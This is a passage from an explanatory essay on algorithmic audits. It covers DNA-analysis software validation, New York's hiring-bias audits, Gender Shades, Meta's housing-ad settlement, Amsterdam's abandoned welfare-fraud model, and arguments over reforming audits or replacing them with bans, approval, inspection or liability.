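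| What the standard aims for | What it requires | What laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the software together with the people who use it | "Evaluating user input parameters" | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors in their main tests |
| Judging results against expectations set in advance | To "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Maryland's police laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and reported that the software performed "as expected" |
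| Testing enough samples | "Sufficient studies" | Maryland tested precision on one four-person mixture, while New York City's laboratory used eight samples |
| Setting limits on when to use the software | No explicit requirement to set any | No laboratory used the failures it saw to rule out a type of sample |

The choice in the first row matters because analysts in real cases don't know the true number of contributors, so a test that supplies it leaves out a common source of error. When analysts at New York's laboratory estimated the number, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of the software's false negatives occurred in mixtures like these.

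The New York laboratory argues in its report that a trained analyst would notice an "unintuitive" result and run the software again. That may be true, but the laboratory didn't test it. Its reports and others also tend to describe mistakes as "not unexpected". Without an expectation written down beforehand, a reader can't tell what would have counted as a failure.

Vague wording gives laboratories some freedom to design their tests, which they need because they handle different kinds of samples. The researchers reply that the standard could require each laboratory to state a threshold for acceptable errors but let it choose that threshold. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which draws on experience of auditing under New York's hiring law, similarly calls for criteria based on "verifiable or observable conditions".

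Three of the five reports are older than ASB 018, and only the Maryland report includes a claim of compliance, so the study shows what the standard permits but not what effect it had. Still, if a laboratory could meet the standard with a report written years earlier, the standard can't have required much improvement. The researchers estimate that around 100 such reports should exist in the United States, so these five may not be typical. An official assessor might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did.

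### Why the audits fell short

New York's most urgent problem is coverage, because the department can't easily punish an employer that may be exempt. But better enforcement alone would mostly produce more reports like those Gerchick and colleagues read, with pooled data and large numbers of people missing. Wide coverage isn't enough either. The EU's named platforms can't opt out of Article 37, and a forensic laboratory can't skip its tests, yet both can satisfy an auditor who measures something easier than what the rule is about.

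Unlike the other two regimes, New York requires every auditor to report the same metric, the impact ratio. The metric is crude, but because every audit included it, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset, recalculate the results under different assumptions and find ratios that were inconsistent with the formula. Nobody could do the same with the platform reports, whose auditors measured different things, or with DNA audits that never state a pass mark. An exact requirement can still lead to a poor audit, but it gives outsiders a much better chance of proving that the audit is poor.

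Tougher enforcement can also make audits less informative if it falls hardest on those who admit to problems. A New York employer that posts a low ratio gives plaintiffs evidence they would not get from one that claims an exemption. KPMG's candour about its evidence led to a worse result for TikTok. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the limits set in the laboratories' own validation studies. Those limits protected the defendants, but the defence has less basis for challenging results from a laboratory that never sets any.

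## Whether audits change the systems they criticise

A New York employer can post an impact ratio of 0.6 and go on using the same software, since the city's law sets no minimum and the city seldom enforces it. Before an audit's finding has any consequence, roughly five things have to happen, and each can fail:

1. Someone publishes the finding. Several New York employers paid for an audit and then declined to post it.
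2. People notice. A conference paper about a city's benefits tool may reach other researchers and nobody in the city.
3. The finding reaches somebody with the power to act, such as the company, a regulator, a court or a legislature. Outside auditors seldom have that power. Bekavac and Mayer accept that their own audit of X is open to the criticism that outsiders do the scrutiny while the audited firm decides what to change.
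4. That body responds. It might repair the system, restrict it, withdraw it, or deny that anything is wrong. In the survey of auditors described earlier, 80% had recommended changes that the auditee didn't make.
5. Somebody checks whether the response worked. This is hard if the first auditors didn't publish their code and data, as Mosnar and colleagues found with TikTok.

### Facial recognition: naming the companies

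The best-known attempt to follow a finding through these steps began with an audit of software that labels faces as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, a set with far more darker-skinned people than earlier collections. In spring 2017 the products' overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%. No product's error rate was above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. Poor photographs don't fully explain the gap, because the pattern also appeared among South African members, whose pictures were consistently good.

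In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed, which gave them time to respond before publication. The *New York Times* covered the results in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two did so after about 190 days. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for its worst-classified and best-classified groups:

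| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, because none of them wanted to be the one that hadn't improved. The comparison with Kairos and Amazon fits that explanation but can't establish it. There are no 2017 figures for those two, so nobody knows how much they had improved by 2018. The researchers also chose them deliberately, Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon because it promoted its product to police.

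Later results make the explanation more plausible. The 2019 paper had named Amazon before the celebrity test described earlier, and by the time of that test Amazon's gap on this task had almost disappeared. Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had named, still had a large gap. The celebrity test used different photographs, so it doesn't exactly measure Amazon's progress.

The repeat test also showed that a claim by IBM was misleading. IBM had run its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17.0%.

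In June 2020 IBM left the facial-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop supplying the technology to police, at least for a time. *Gender Shades* had appeared more than two years earlier, and the announcements came during mass protests over racism in the United States. The protests probably explain the timing better than the audits do, although the audits had given campaigners their evidence.

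### Facebook's housing advertisements

The facial-recognition companies acted without a court order. Facebook's experience shows what can happen when a government steps in. Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics had found that Facebook's system showed some housing and job advertisements mostly to people of one race or sex, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Facebook promised to stop, but according to *Outsider Oversight*, repeated audits found the discrimination continued.

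In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a case with the Justice Department. Meta agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce disparities in who sees them. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

The new system compares the people to whom Meta shows an ad with the people eligible to see it. It counts *impressions*, the number of times the ad appears on someone's screen. If men account for 50% of eligible impressions and 40% of actual ones, and women for 50% and 60%, the disparity is

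½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10

or 10%. When the disparity grows, the system changes Meta's bids for showing the ad to particular users. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta has to keep the racial disparity to 10% or less for 81% of ads.

Meta pays a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check that it meets these targets. The firm recalculates the disparities from totals that Meta supplies and doesn't run its own ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf and hair products. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on.

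The system worked by its own measure. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the disparity was above 10% with the system off and below 10% with it on. This result is partly circular, because the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience and estimated its make-up from the ads that ran with the system on. But the raw shares also changed. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions for a hair-product ad with the system off and 43–44% with it on.

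Meta had also said that it would voluntarily use the system for job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the same hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of the impressions. They tested only one kind of ad, three times per label, but the result suggests that the binding targets for housing mattered more than Meta's voluntary commitment.

The ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average when the system was on, and the advertiser paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. The targets would even allow Meta to show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, because the measured disparity between the sexes would be zero.

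The settlement also weights all ads equally, regardless of size, so Meta could leave out the largest 19% and still meet the racial target. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta leaves out large ads, only that Guidehouse doesn't check for it.

### Why organisations abandon systems

Sometimes critics want an organisation to stop using a system altogether. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that people had campaigned against. In 24 cases, at least one organisation had dropped the system. They found the cases through research papers, experts and databases of AI incidents, then built a timeline of each from news stories, court papers and other public documents.

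They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People discover the system or its harm, diagnose the problem, tell others about it and argue with the system's owner. The owner or a public authority then makes a decision, and if the system is withdrawn, someone has to deal with what it leaves behind. Audits are mainly used in the diagnosis phase, and they call large, targeted audits "highly effective". Many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they restricted facial recognition.

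Other kinds of pressure often did as much or more:

- **Press.** Oregon decided to drop a tool for screening child-abuse reports two weeks after an Associated Press story. The pilot had been running for four years.
- **Protest.** British students demonstrated against exam grades that an algorithm had assigned, and exam boards withdrew all of them and used teachers' assessments.
- **Litigation.** Courts ruled against algorithms that had cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas and Idaho. The Idaho case took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 in fees for experts.

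These routes also overlap. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care. This audit gave campaigners figures to use before the state had cut anyone's hours. Where auditors can't get such data, campaigns may stall. Jordan's government won't reveal which poverty indicators its cash-assistance algorithm uses, and the algorithm was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

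The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. The researchers chose cases partly because they were well documented in public, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. They also counted a system as abandoned even if only one user gave it up. Some cities dropped the predictive-policing product PredPol, for instance, while dozens of others kept their contracts and the company changed its name. The study doesn't count how many systems were abandoned because of an audit. Such a count would be difficult because most owners stopped voluntarily and few gave reasons. Some may have had undisclosed financial motives.

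Dropping a system seldom helped the people it had already harmed, because most owners didn't reopen past decisions. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs and nothing to hundreds of others with similar cuts. But in the Netherlands, outside audits of an algorithm used to check student grants led to recourse for the people affected, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

### What academic auditors ask for

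Birhane and colleagues found that the academic studies they reviewed rarely combined their findings with demands for concrete, systemic change. Among audits of products, models and algorithms, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias and only 14% mentioned accountability. Accountability appeared in 33% of the abstracts of studies that looked at a system's wider surroundings, such as the families and social workers who deal with a child-welfare score, but there were only about 15 such studies.

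A word count of abstracts is a rough measure, since an author can demand a change without using the word "accountability". But the result fits Birhane and colleagues' explanation that academics mostly aim to publish and often don't involve the people a system affects.

Birhane and colleagues also compared academics with other auditors and judged that journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to lawsuits, new rules and changes at Facebook, Amazon and Google. Campaign groups were also effective, often through the courts, while the effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear or confidential. Audits seemed to be more effective when they named the target and said exactly what it should do.

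That advice is sensible, but the comparison isn't a fair test of it. It sets 341 academic papers, including obscure ones, against work from two of the most prominent news outlets. Academia would compare better if the study had included only famous academic audits, or every newspaper story about an algorithm.

### Settling a fact or opening a question

An audit might still matter if nobody fixes the system it criticises. Geiger and colleagues argue that audits often fail to settle a dispute but can deepen the public's understanding of it. They separate *matters of fact*, which an auditor tries to settle with evidence, from *matters of concern*, where people also disagree about which question to ask. For example, an auditor can use statistics to test whether a coin is biased, but not to determine whether a decision should be made by tossing it.

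They apply this distinction to four cases:

| System | What auditors reported | What people went on to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis (*Gender Shades*) | Far more errors for darker-skinned women | Whether police should use even accurate facial recognition |
| COMPAS risk scores | Black defendants who weren't rearrested were almost twice as likely to have been rated high risk | Which errors matter, and whether arrest records measure crime or policing |
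| Pymetrics hiring games | No group below the four-fifths threshold, with combinations of race and sex untested | Whether to trust an audit that the company paid for and co-wrote |
| ShotSpotter gunshot detection | Police reported no crime after 86% of alerts over 21 months | Which neighbourhoods the police should monitor, and who can check the results |

The makers of COMPAS and ShotSpotter contested the auditors' facts, while the facial-analysis companies and pymetrics did not. ShotSpotter offered to show the ACLU its code confidentially, but without any data, and the ACLU declined. When other auditors used police records instead, a report that ShotSpotter had commissioned called the records incomplete.

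Geiger and colleagues still see gains in all four. Courts had used COMPAS since 2001, but many people first heard of it through ProPublica's audit in 2016. The dispute over the pymetrics audit led the conference that had published it to introduce rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

The argument is persuasive about facial recognition, because making the product more accurate doesn't address objections to the surveillance itself. Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city employees from using the technology, a restriction that lower error rates would not have brought about.

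But the argument is hard to test, because if an audit can succeed either by settling a question or by opening one, it is unclear what would count as failure. Geiger and colleagues tell four histories but don't measure what the public learned. A better debate also does little for a defendant already in jail. Legal challenges to COMPAS failed, partly because courts treated its scores as recommendations.

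### The audits nobody hears about

Almost all this evidence comes from audits that attracted attention. Suppose auditors publish 1,000 audits and 50 of them lead to a change. The press covers 40 of those 50, because a company backing down is news, and 60 of the other 950. A researcher who relies on press coverage will find 100 audits, 40 of them successful, and might conclude that 40% of audits lead to a change when the true figure is 5%. Researchers could also underestimate the effect of audits, since companies sometimes fix a fault quietly and never credit the auditor.

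Few studies of audits have a comparison group, so a company that improved after an audit might have improved anyway, especially if its whole industry was advancing quickly. Evidence from other kinds of inspection is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* cites one study in which food businesses followed safety rules better once their inspection results had to be public, and others in which similar schemes had no effect. In one review, restaurant grading led to inflated grades and drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

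Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. Researchers could list audits as they appear and follow all of them for a few years, including those that get no press coverage. An auditor who tests ten vendors could name five at random, then retest all ten before naming the rest. The delay would have to be short, because customers of the other five would be using faulty software in the meantime.

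## Whether to reform auditing or replace it

Better evidence about how often audits work would not settle what to do about the ones that fail. Guillaud observes that auditing has become the main way of regulating AI almost everywhere, and he worries that it will become the only way and grow less effective through overuse. Some critics want to reform auditing, while others want governments to rely on something else, such as bans, licences or lawsuits.

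The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because an audit supplies evidence about a system and, under laws like New York's, is also the main form of control over it. Someone could want to replace audits as the main form of control but keep using them to gather evidence.

### The case for reform

Laid out in steps, the reformers' case is:

1. Automated decisions often do harm that neither the people affected nor the people running the system can see.
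2. Audits reveal some of that harm.
3. Companies, regulators and courts sometimes act on what auditors find.
4. When audits fail, the cause is usually a known defect in their scope, access, independence or enforcement.
5. Lawmakers can repair those defects.
6. So they should repair auditing and keep relying on it.

The first three steps are well supported. Doctors used the hospital software's scores and apparently didn't notice that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for help. Outside audits have contributed to moratoriums, lawsuits, recalls and redesigns, according to *Outsider Oversight*.

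Reformers also agree on many of the repairs. Costanza-Chock and colleagues drew six recommendations from their survey of auditors:

- require independent audits against clearly defined standards
- tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them
- make companies disclose the key findings, so that other experts can review them
- take account of real harm, for instance through a standard system for reporting incidents
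- involve the people whom the system is most likely to harm
- evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them

Consumer Reports (2022), an American consumer organisation, also wants the government to set the standards, especially for systems with significant legal effects. Until it does, public-interest researchers have to fill the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that auditors need a clear remit and should audit a system repeatedly throughout its life, because a tool that looks fair in the laboratory may discriminate in use. Magaard thinks the main shortage in the Global South is money, because skilled auditors appear once someone pays for audits. The development agencies and foundations that fund much of the region's AI could therefore make independent evaluation a condition of their grants.

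None of the six recommendations would by itself oblige a company to fix a fault or stop using a system.

The fifth step is the weakest. The repairs are technically possible, but legislators have to pass them into law. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, notes that industry objects less to audits than to prohibitions, so audits are easier to enact. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and endorsed voluntary frameworks.

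Some of that goodwill probably depends on audits staying mild. A company that has to accept an auditor it didn't choose, publish the results and meet a pass mark has almost as much reason to lobby against the law as one facing a ban. Reformers sometimes win, as Colorado's testing rules for life insurers show, but they can't assume that a strong audit law will be as easy to pass as a weak one.

### The case for replacement

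In the opinion piece *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, Mona Sloane argues that auditing is potentially useful but has a serious flaw, which is that nobody has clearly defined an algorithmic audit. As a result, audits can become "toothless reputation polishers". Worse, they can lend respectability to technology that nobody should be using.

A critique by the AI Now Institute, written around 2023, extends this into an argument about power. It groups audits with impact assessments and laws that give researchers access to company data. All three require a company to inspect, document or disclose something but don't forbid any particular conduct. A large company can treat compliance as a routine expense. It can also help decide what compliance involves, because the law often doesn't specify which harms count. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, proposed using its own methods for audits under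 the EU's Digital Services Act.

*No More Plaudits for Algorithm Audits* (2026), by Alicia DeVrio and David Gray Widder, is the most recent of these attacks. Bekavac and Mayer cite it for three criticisms: audits document harms that are already known, they leave the burden of scrutiny with outsiders, and they leave the power to act with the audited firm. Sloane and the AI Now Institute add two, that an audit takes the system's existence for granted and that auditing draws attention away from stronger rules. Some of these five criticisms could be right even if others are wrong.

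### Are the harms already known?

By 2020, people who followed the subject already knew that Facebook's advertising system could discriminate. But Facebook kept insisting that it had solved the problem, so later audits were still useful for showing that it had not.

In other cases nobody knew there was a problem. Researchers had checked pymetrics' hiring games twice before Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact. Magaard reports four recurring faults in systems across the Global South, none of them obvious to the people affected. Developers predict what is easy to predict instead of what matters, models score populations missing from their training data, bias persists after developers remove attributes such as race, and performance claims fail once someone considers how rare the predicted event is.

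In a hypothetical example, a vendor advertises a child-welfare tool as "90% accurate". The tool flags 90% of families where a child is in serious danger and 10% of the others. In a city of 10,000 families, 100 have a child in danger, so the tool correctly flags 90 families and wrongly flags 990. It is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 families, as advertised, but 11 of every 12 families it flags have no child in serious danger. A mother in one of those families knows that the tool was wrong about her, but she has no way to know that it is wrong about nearly every family it flags.

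People can also suspect a harm for years without being able to prove it. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that concerns about the Dutch student-grant algorithm came before the outside audits. The agency then gave the auditors its data and documents, and the audits confirmed that the algorithm discriminated. The people affected got recourse only after the audits.

So this criticism applies mainly to repeat studies of a known fault. Before starting one, a researcher could ask whether doubt about the harm is what is delaying a remedy. If the system's owner already accepts the finding but prefers not to act, a more precise estimate is unlikely to help.

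### Who does the work?

The complaint about the burden on outsiders is largely correct. According to the AI Now Institute, laws that give researchers access to data depend on a large body of researchers with plenty of time, money and expertise, and no such body exists. These laws also let platforms control access. A platform can interpret "researcher" so narrowly that it excludes journalists and campaigners, object that a request isn't feasible, or insist on reviewing a paper before publication and then claim that its findings are trade secrets. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

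This criticism also applies to one of the reformers' own proposals, which is to involve the people most at risk. That can mean asking a single parent who has just lost her benefits to spend evenings helping a city fix its software. Paying her would help, and a levy on the organisations that own the systems could fund the payments. However, the AI Now Institute warns against confusing this kind of participation with democratic control.

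Litigation can also place a heavy burden on outsiders, as the lawsuit over home care in Idaho did, so replacing audits with lawsuits wouldn't necessarily spare them. The burden on outsiders is a reason to have a public body do the checking or to make the system's owner prove its case. The AI Now Institute still wants outside research to continue. It calls access to platform data beneficial and wants legal protection for researchers who scrape websites, but it objects to using their work as a substitute for other remedies.

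### Who decides afterwards?

In Diakopoulos's view, an audit doesn't ensure accountability, because someone else has to understand and use the information it produces. If that is left to the audited organization, the information may not be used. Internal auditors are in the weakest position, because their company can get rid of them. Twitter disbanded its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

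A reformer can answer that a law or a court can attach consequences to an audit's result, as Meta's settlement over housing advertisements did. This is a good answer, but it concedes that the settlement's targets controlled Meta's conduct, while the consulting firm only measured whether Meta met them. If Meta had been free to ignore the targets, better measurements wouldn't have helped anyone looking for a flat.

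### Should the system exist at all?

Sloane's harshest charge is that audits can legitimise technologies that "shouldn't even exist because they are based on dangerous pseudoscience". But auditors can test for pseudoscience. If a vendor says its software can read honesty from a face, an auditor can check whether the scores are related to honesty, and a failed test might take the product off the market. An audit that skipped this test and reported only that men and women received equal scores would deserve Sloane's criticism.

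A system that works as intended is a harder case for auditing. The AI Now Institute quotes two other critics, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" Accuracy tests can't answer that question, so Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to cover the choice of objective too.

Taking a system's existence for granted is a bigger problem when nobody has to make the decision it automates. The MIT Press book on auditing opens with a decision that someone does have to make, the allocation of donated kidneys. There are fewer kidneys than patients, so some rule is needed to allocate them. Guillaud describes a long exchange between doctors and patients in which people check the formula for disparities by age, sex, region and ethnicity, then revise it as medical knowledge improves. An audit can safely assume there that an allocation rule should exist.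 But no employer has to infer its workers' moods from their faces, and an auditor who goes straight to the error rates of a system that does so skips the most important question, which is whether the employer should use it at all.

Geiger and colleagues want auditors to open up such questions. That seems reasonable to ask of a journalist or a university researcher, but it is less realistic for a firm whose client decides whether to rehire it next year.

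Some systems may also be too large to audit in any general way. According to the AI Now Institute, O'Neil once said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template. She still audits for a living, and on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discussed where audits improve outcomes and where they risk creating a false sense of security.

### Do audits crowd out stronger rules?

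The AI Now Institute says audits are displacing measures that would require more fundamental change. This may be its most important claim and is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the laws New York would have passed if it hadn't chosen bias audits.

California's recent record counts against a strong version of the claim. In September 2026, the state set rules for AI auditors and banned several uses of AI at work. That month, it also required companies that offer companion chatbots to submit to independent child-safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Legislators there evidently didn't feel they had to choose between audits and bans. But California has unusually strong unions and an unusually active legislature, and a city council with time for only one AI law might well pick the one employers object to least.

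### What other controls would need

Critics of auditing have proposed or praised several other forms of control. Each would change who has to act, but most would still require someone to examine the system.

| Control | What changes | Evidence someone still has to gather |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Nobody may use software for that purpose | Whether a product does the banned thing |
| Approval before use | The system stays off until its owner proves its case | Test results against a pass mark |
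| Inspection by a regulator | An official can demand files and answers | Whether the company broke a specific rule |
| Liability | A company pays for the harm it causes | The harm, its cause and often a better alternative |
| Right to contest | A person can challenge her own decision | The reasons for the decision |
| Declining to automate | People decide instead | How well those people decide |

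**A ban** needs the least evidence to adopt, because people who think no employer should monitor its workers' feelings don't need to know how accurate the software is. Enforcing a ban, however, may require testing the software. One of California's new laws forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, with an exception for safety. If a vendor renamed its emotion score "engagement", an inspector would have to find out what the score measures. She might run a counterfactual test, as auditors already do, by showing the software two recordings of the same worker doing the same task, once smiling and once frowning.

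Requiring approval before use mainly changes what happens when the evidence is poor. Suppose a test is too small to show whether a hiring tool treats two groups differently. An audit law like New York's lets the employer keep using the tool while the result is disputed. If the tool instead needed approval, with the difference between groups limited to 2 points, the vendor would have to collect more data before selling the tool.

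Requiring approval before launch delays tools, including those that would have helped people. Tests done before approval can't draw on records of real use, so a regulator would need to review the tools again after launch. Approval is also worth little if applicants assess their own tools, as the EU's AI Act will let providers of hiring tools do.

Among the approaches it compares with broad audits, the AI Now Institute views **inspection by regulators** most favourably. It cites the Australian case against Trivago and the British privacy regulator's investigation of Clearview AI, which led in 2022 to a fine of more than £7.5 million and an order to delete data about people in the UK. In both cases, investigators examined whether the company had broken a specific rule and could draw on other evidence, such as testimony from executives.

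The contrast is useful, but the AI Now Institute itself calls the Trivago investigation an audit, and it meets the definition of one. It stands out because it had a clear rule, legal powers and an auditor the company didn't choose, and reformers want all three. In an earlier report, the Ada Lovelace Institute also considers how new powers for regulators could strengthen the methods that independent auditors already use. But regulators may not use their powers diligently, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows.

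Liability depends heavily on audit evidence. Under American adverse impact law, which dates back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a worker can answer a defence of business necessity by pointing to an equally effective practice that would exclude fewer people. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) observes that claimants increasingly need methods for showing that such an alternative exists. For hiring software, this could mean training other models and comparing their accuracy and impact ratios, using data that only the employer or vendor holds. Employers have some reason not to look for alternatives themselves, since changing a test to help one group may bring a lawsuit from another.

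Bekavac and Mayer similarly point out that American and EU law protect online platforms from much of the liability for what users post, but not necessarily for the platforms' own design choices. An auditor who traced a harm to a boost for paying accounts would have found evidence of a design choice. In 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether the American protection covers algorithmic recommendations, so it isn't clear how much such evidence would help a plaintiff.

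### California's law on dismissal by software

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", combines a ban, a requirement for human review and a right to information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, say no other American state has such a ban.

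Under the law, an employer may not rely *solely* on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies *primarily* on software, a person must corroborate the result with information from outside the system (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026). The employer must then notify the worker and, if she asks, describe the data about her that it used.

Newsom had vetoed a different version in 2025 because he considered its notice requirement too burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). The new bill required notice only after the decision. An early draft of the new bill would also have banned tools that try to predict employees' behaviour. According to Tobey and colleagues, the version that passed has a narrower ban, on using software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights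 and punishing them for it.

The ban on relying solely on software is clear but easy to comply with, since a manager could approve every recommendation with a click. The AI Now Institute, which favours firm rules, has little faith in human review as a safeguard. It says such review is typically superficial because people defer to the software, and that it can help managers avoid responsibility. The requirement for outside information is meant to prevent superficial review, but someone has to check whether it does.

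Suppose an employer's software recommends dismissing 200 warehouse workers in a year, and managers agree in 197 cases. The software may be very good, or the managers may not be reading the files. An investigator could check how long each review took and which records the manager opened. She could also add to the queue 20 invented cases in which the attendance records plainly contradict the recommendation. If managers approved 18 of those dismissals, they weren't corroborating the software's recommendations. This would be an audit of the whole decision process, and without something like it the rule would probably be hard to enforce well.

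The word "primarily" may also cause trouble. Like New York's audit law, the rule depends on how much weight the employer gives the software, and a Californian employer could call its software one factor among several. The version of the bill considered by the state Senate allowed enforcement by the Labor Commissioner or public prosecutors, as well as civil actions, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2026). Whoever enforced the rule would need the employer's records to dispute its description of the software.

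The notice could still be more useful to an individual worker than a published impact ratio. If the software marked her absent on days when she was on approved leave, she can show that from her own data. But she can't tell from one file whether the software treats pregnant workers worse than others. The law covers only discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help an applicant rejected because of a hiring score.

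### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam carefully tested a welfare-fraud model and then decided not to use it, as Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. The city wanted software to help choose which benefit applications its staff should investigate, and it hoped to avoid other Dutch authorities' mistakes. It kept nationality and gender out of the inputs, consulted outside experts and tested for bias before launch. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap.

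In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. Bias appeared again, this time against different groups, and the model was no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that needed investigating. The city dropped the project.

A reformer can fairly call this a success. Amsterdam looked for faults, believed the results and stopped before putting the model into general use, whereas Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients for about four years before suspending its model. The pilot also showed that a correction that worked on past cases didn't carry over to new applicants, which tests on old data had missed. This fits the argument in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) that the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

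A critic can reply that the testing came too late. A council representing welfare recipients in the city had opposed the project before the pilot began. Its members didn't want the city to treat applicants as suspects, and a fairer model wouldn't have resolved that objection. On this view, the city spent years and a good deal of money testing a system that the people concerned had already rejected.

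Both seem partly right, because the testing and the council's objection addressed different questions. Officials who thought fraud detection worthwhile had no reason to abandon the model until they learned that it didn't work. The council had a reason from the start but no power to stop the project. If the pilot had gone well, the city might have used the test results to overrule the council. To avoid this, a city could first decide whether the project's purpose is worthwhile, perhaps through a vote of elected councillors after they had heard from the council. It could also write down before the pilot which results would end the project.

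Amsterdam still needs evidence after dropping its model, because its caseworkers have to decide whom to investigate and may have biases of their own. An auditor could compare how often they investigate different groups and how often they find anything, much as she would for software. Declining to automate is sensible when a model offers no improvement, but the city learned that its model offered none by comparing it with people.

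### One ratio under different rules

Audits look nearly impossible to replace as a source of evidence, since even a ban based on principle needs someone to check compliance. The AI Now Institute grants that greater visibility into these systems is valuable and that outside audits have been pivotal for campaigners. Replacing audits as the main form of control is much more plausible, at least where a mistake can leave someone without a job or a month's rent. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* concludes that auditing is "here to stay" in law, so the practical question is mostly what should happen after an audit reports its results.

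In New York, an employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 has to publish the figure but can go on using the tool. If the city required approval first, the vendor would have to fix the gap or justify it before any employer used the tool to screen applicants. In a discrimination suit, the ratio would be part of the plaintiff's opening evidence. If the city banned employers from using software to reject people, nobody would need to calculate the tool's ratio, but applicants would still have good reason to want one calculated for the human recruiters.
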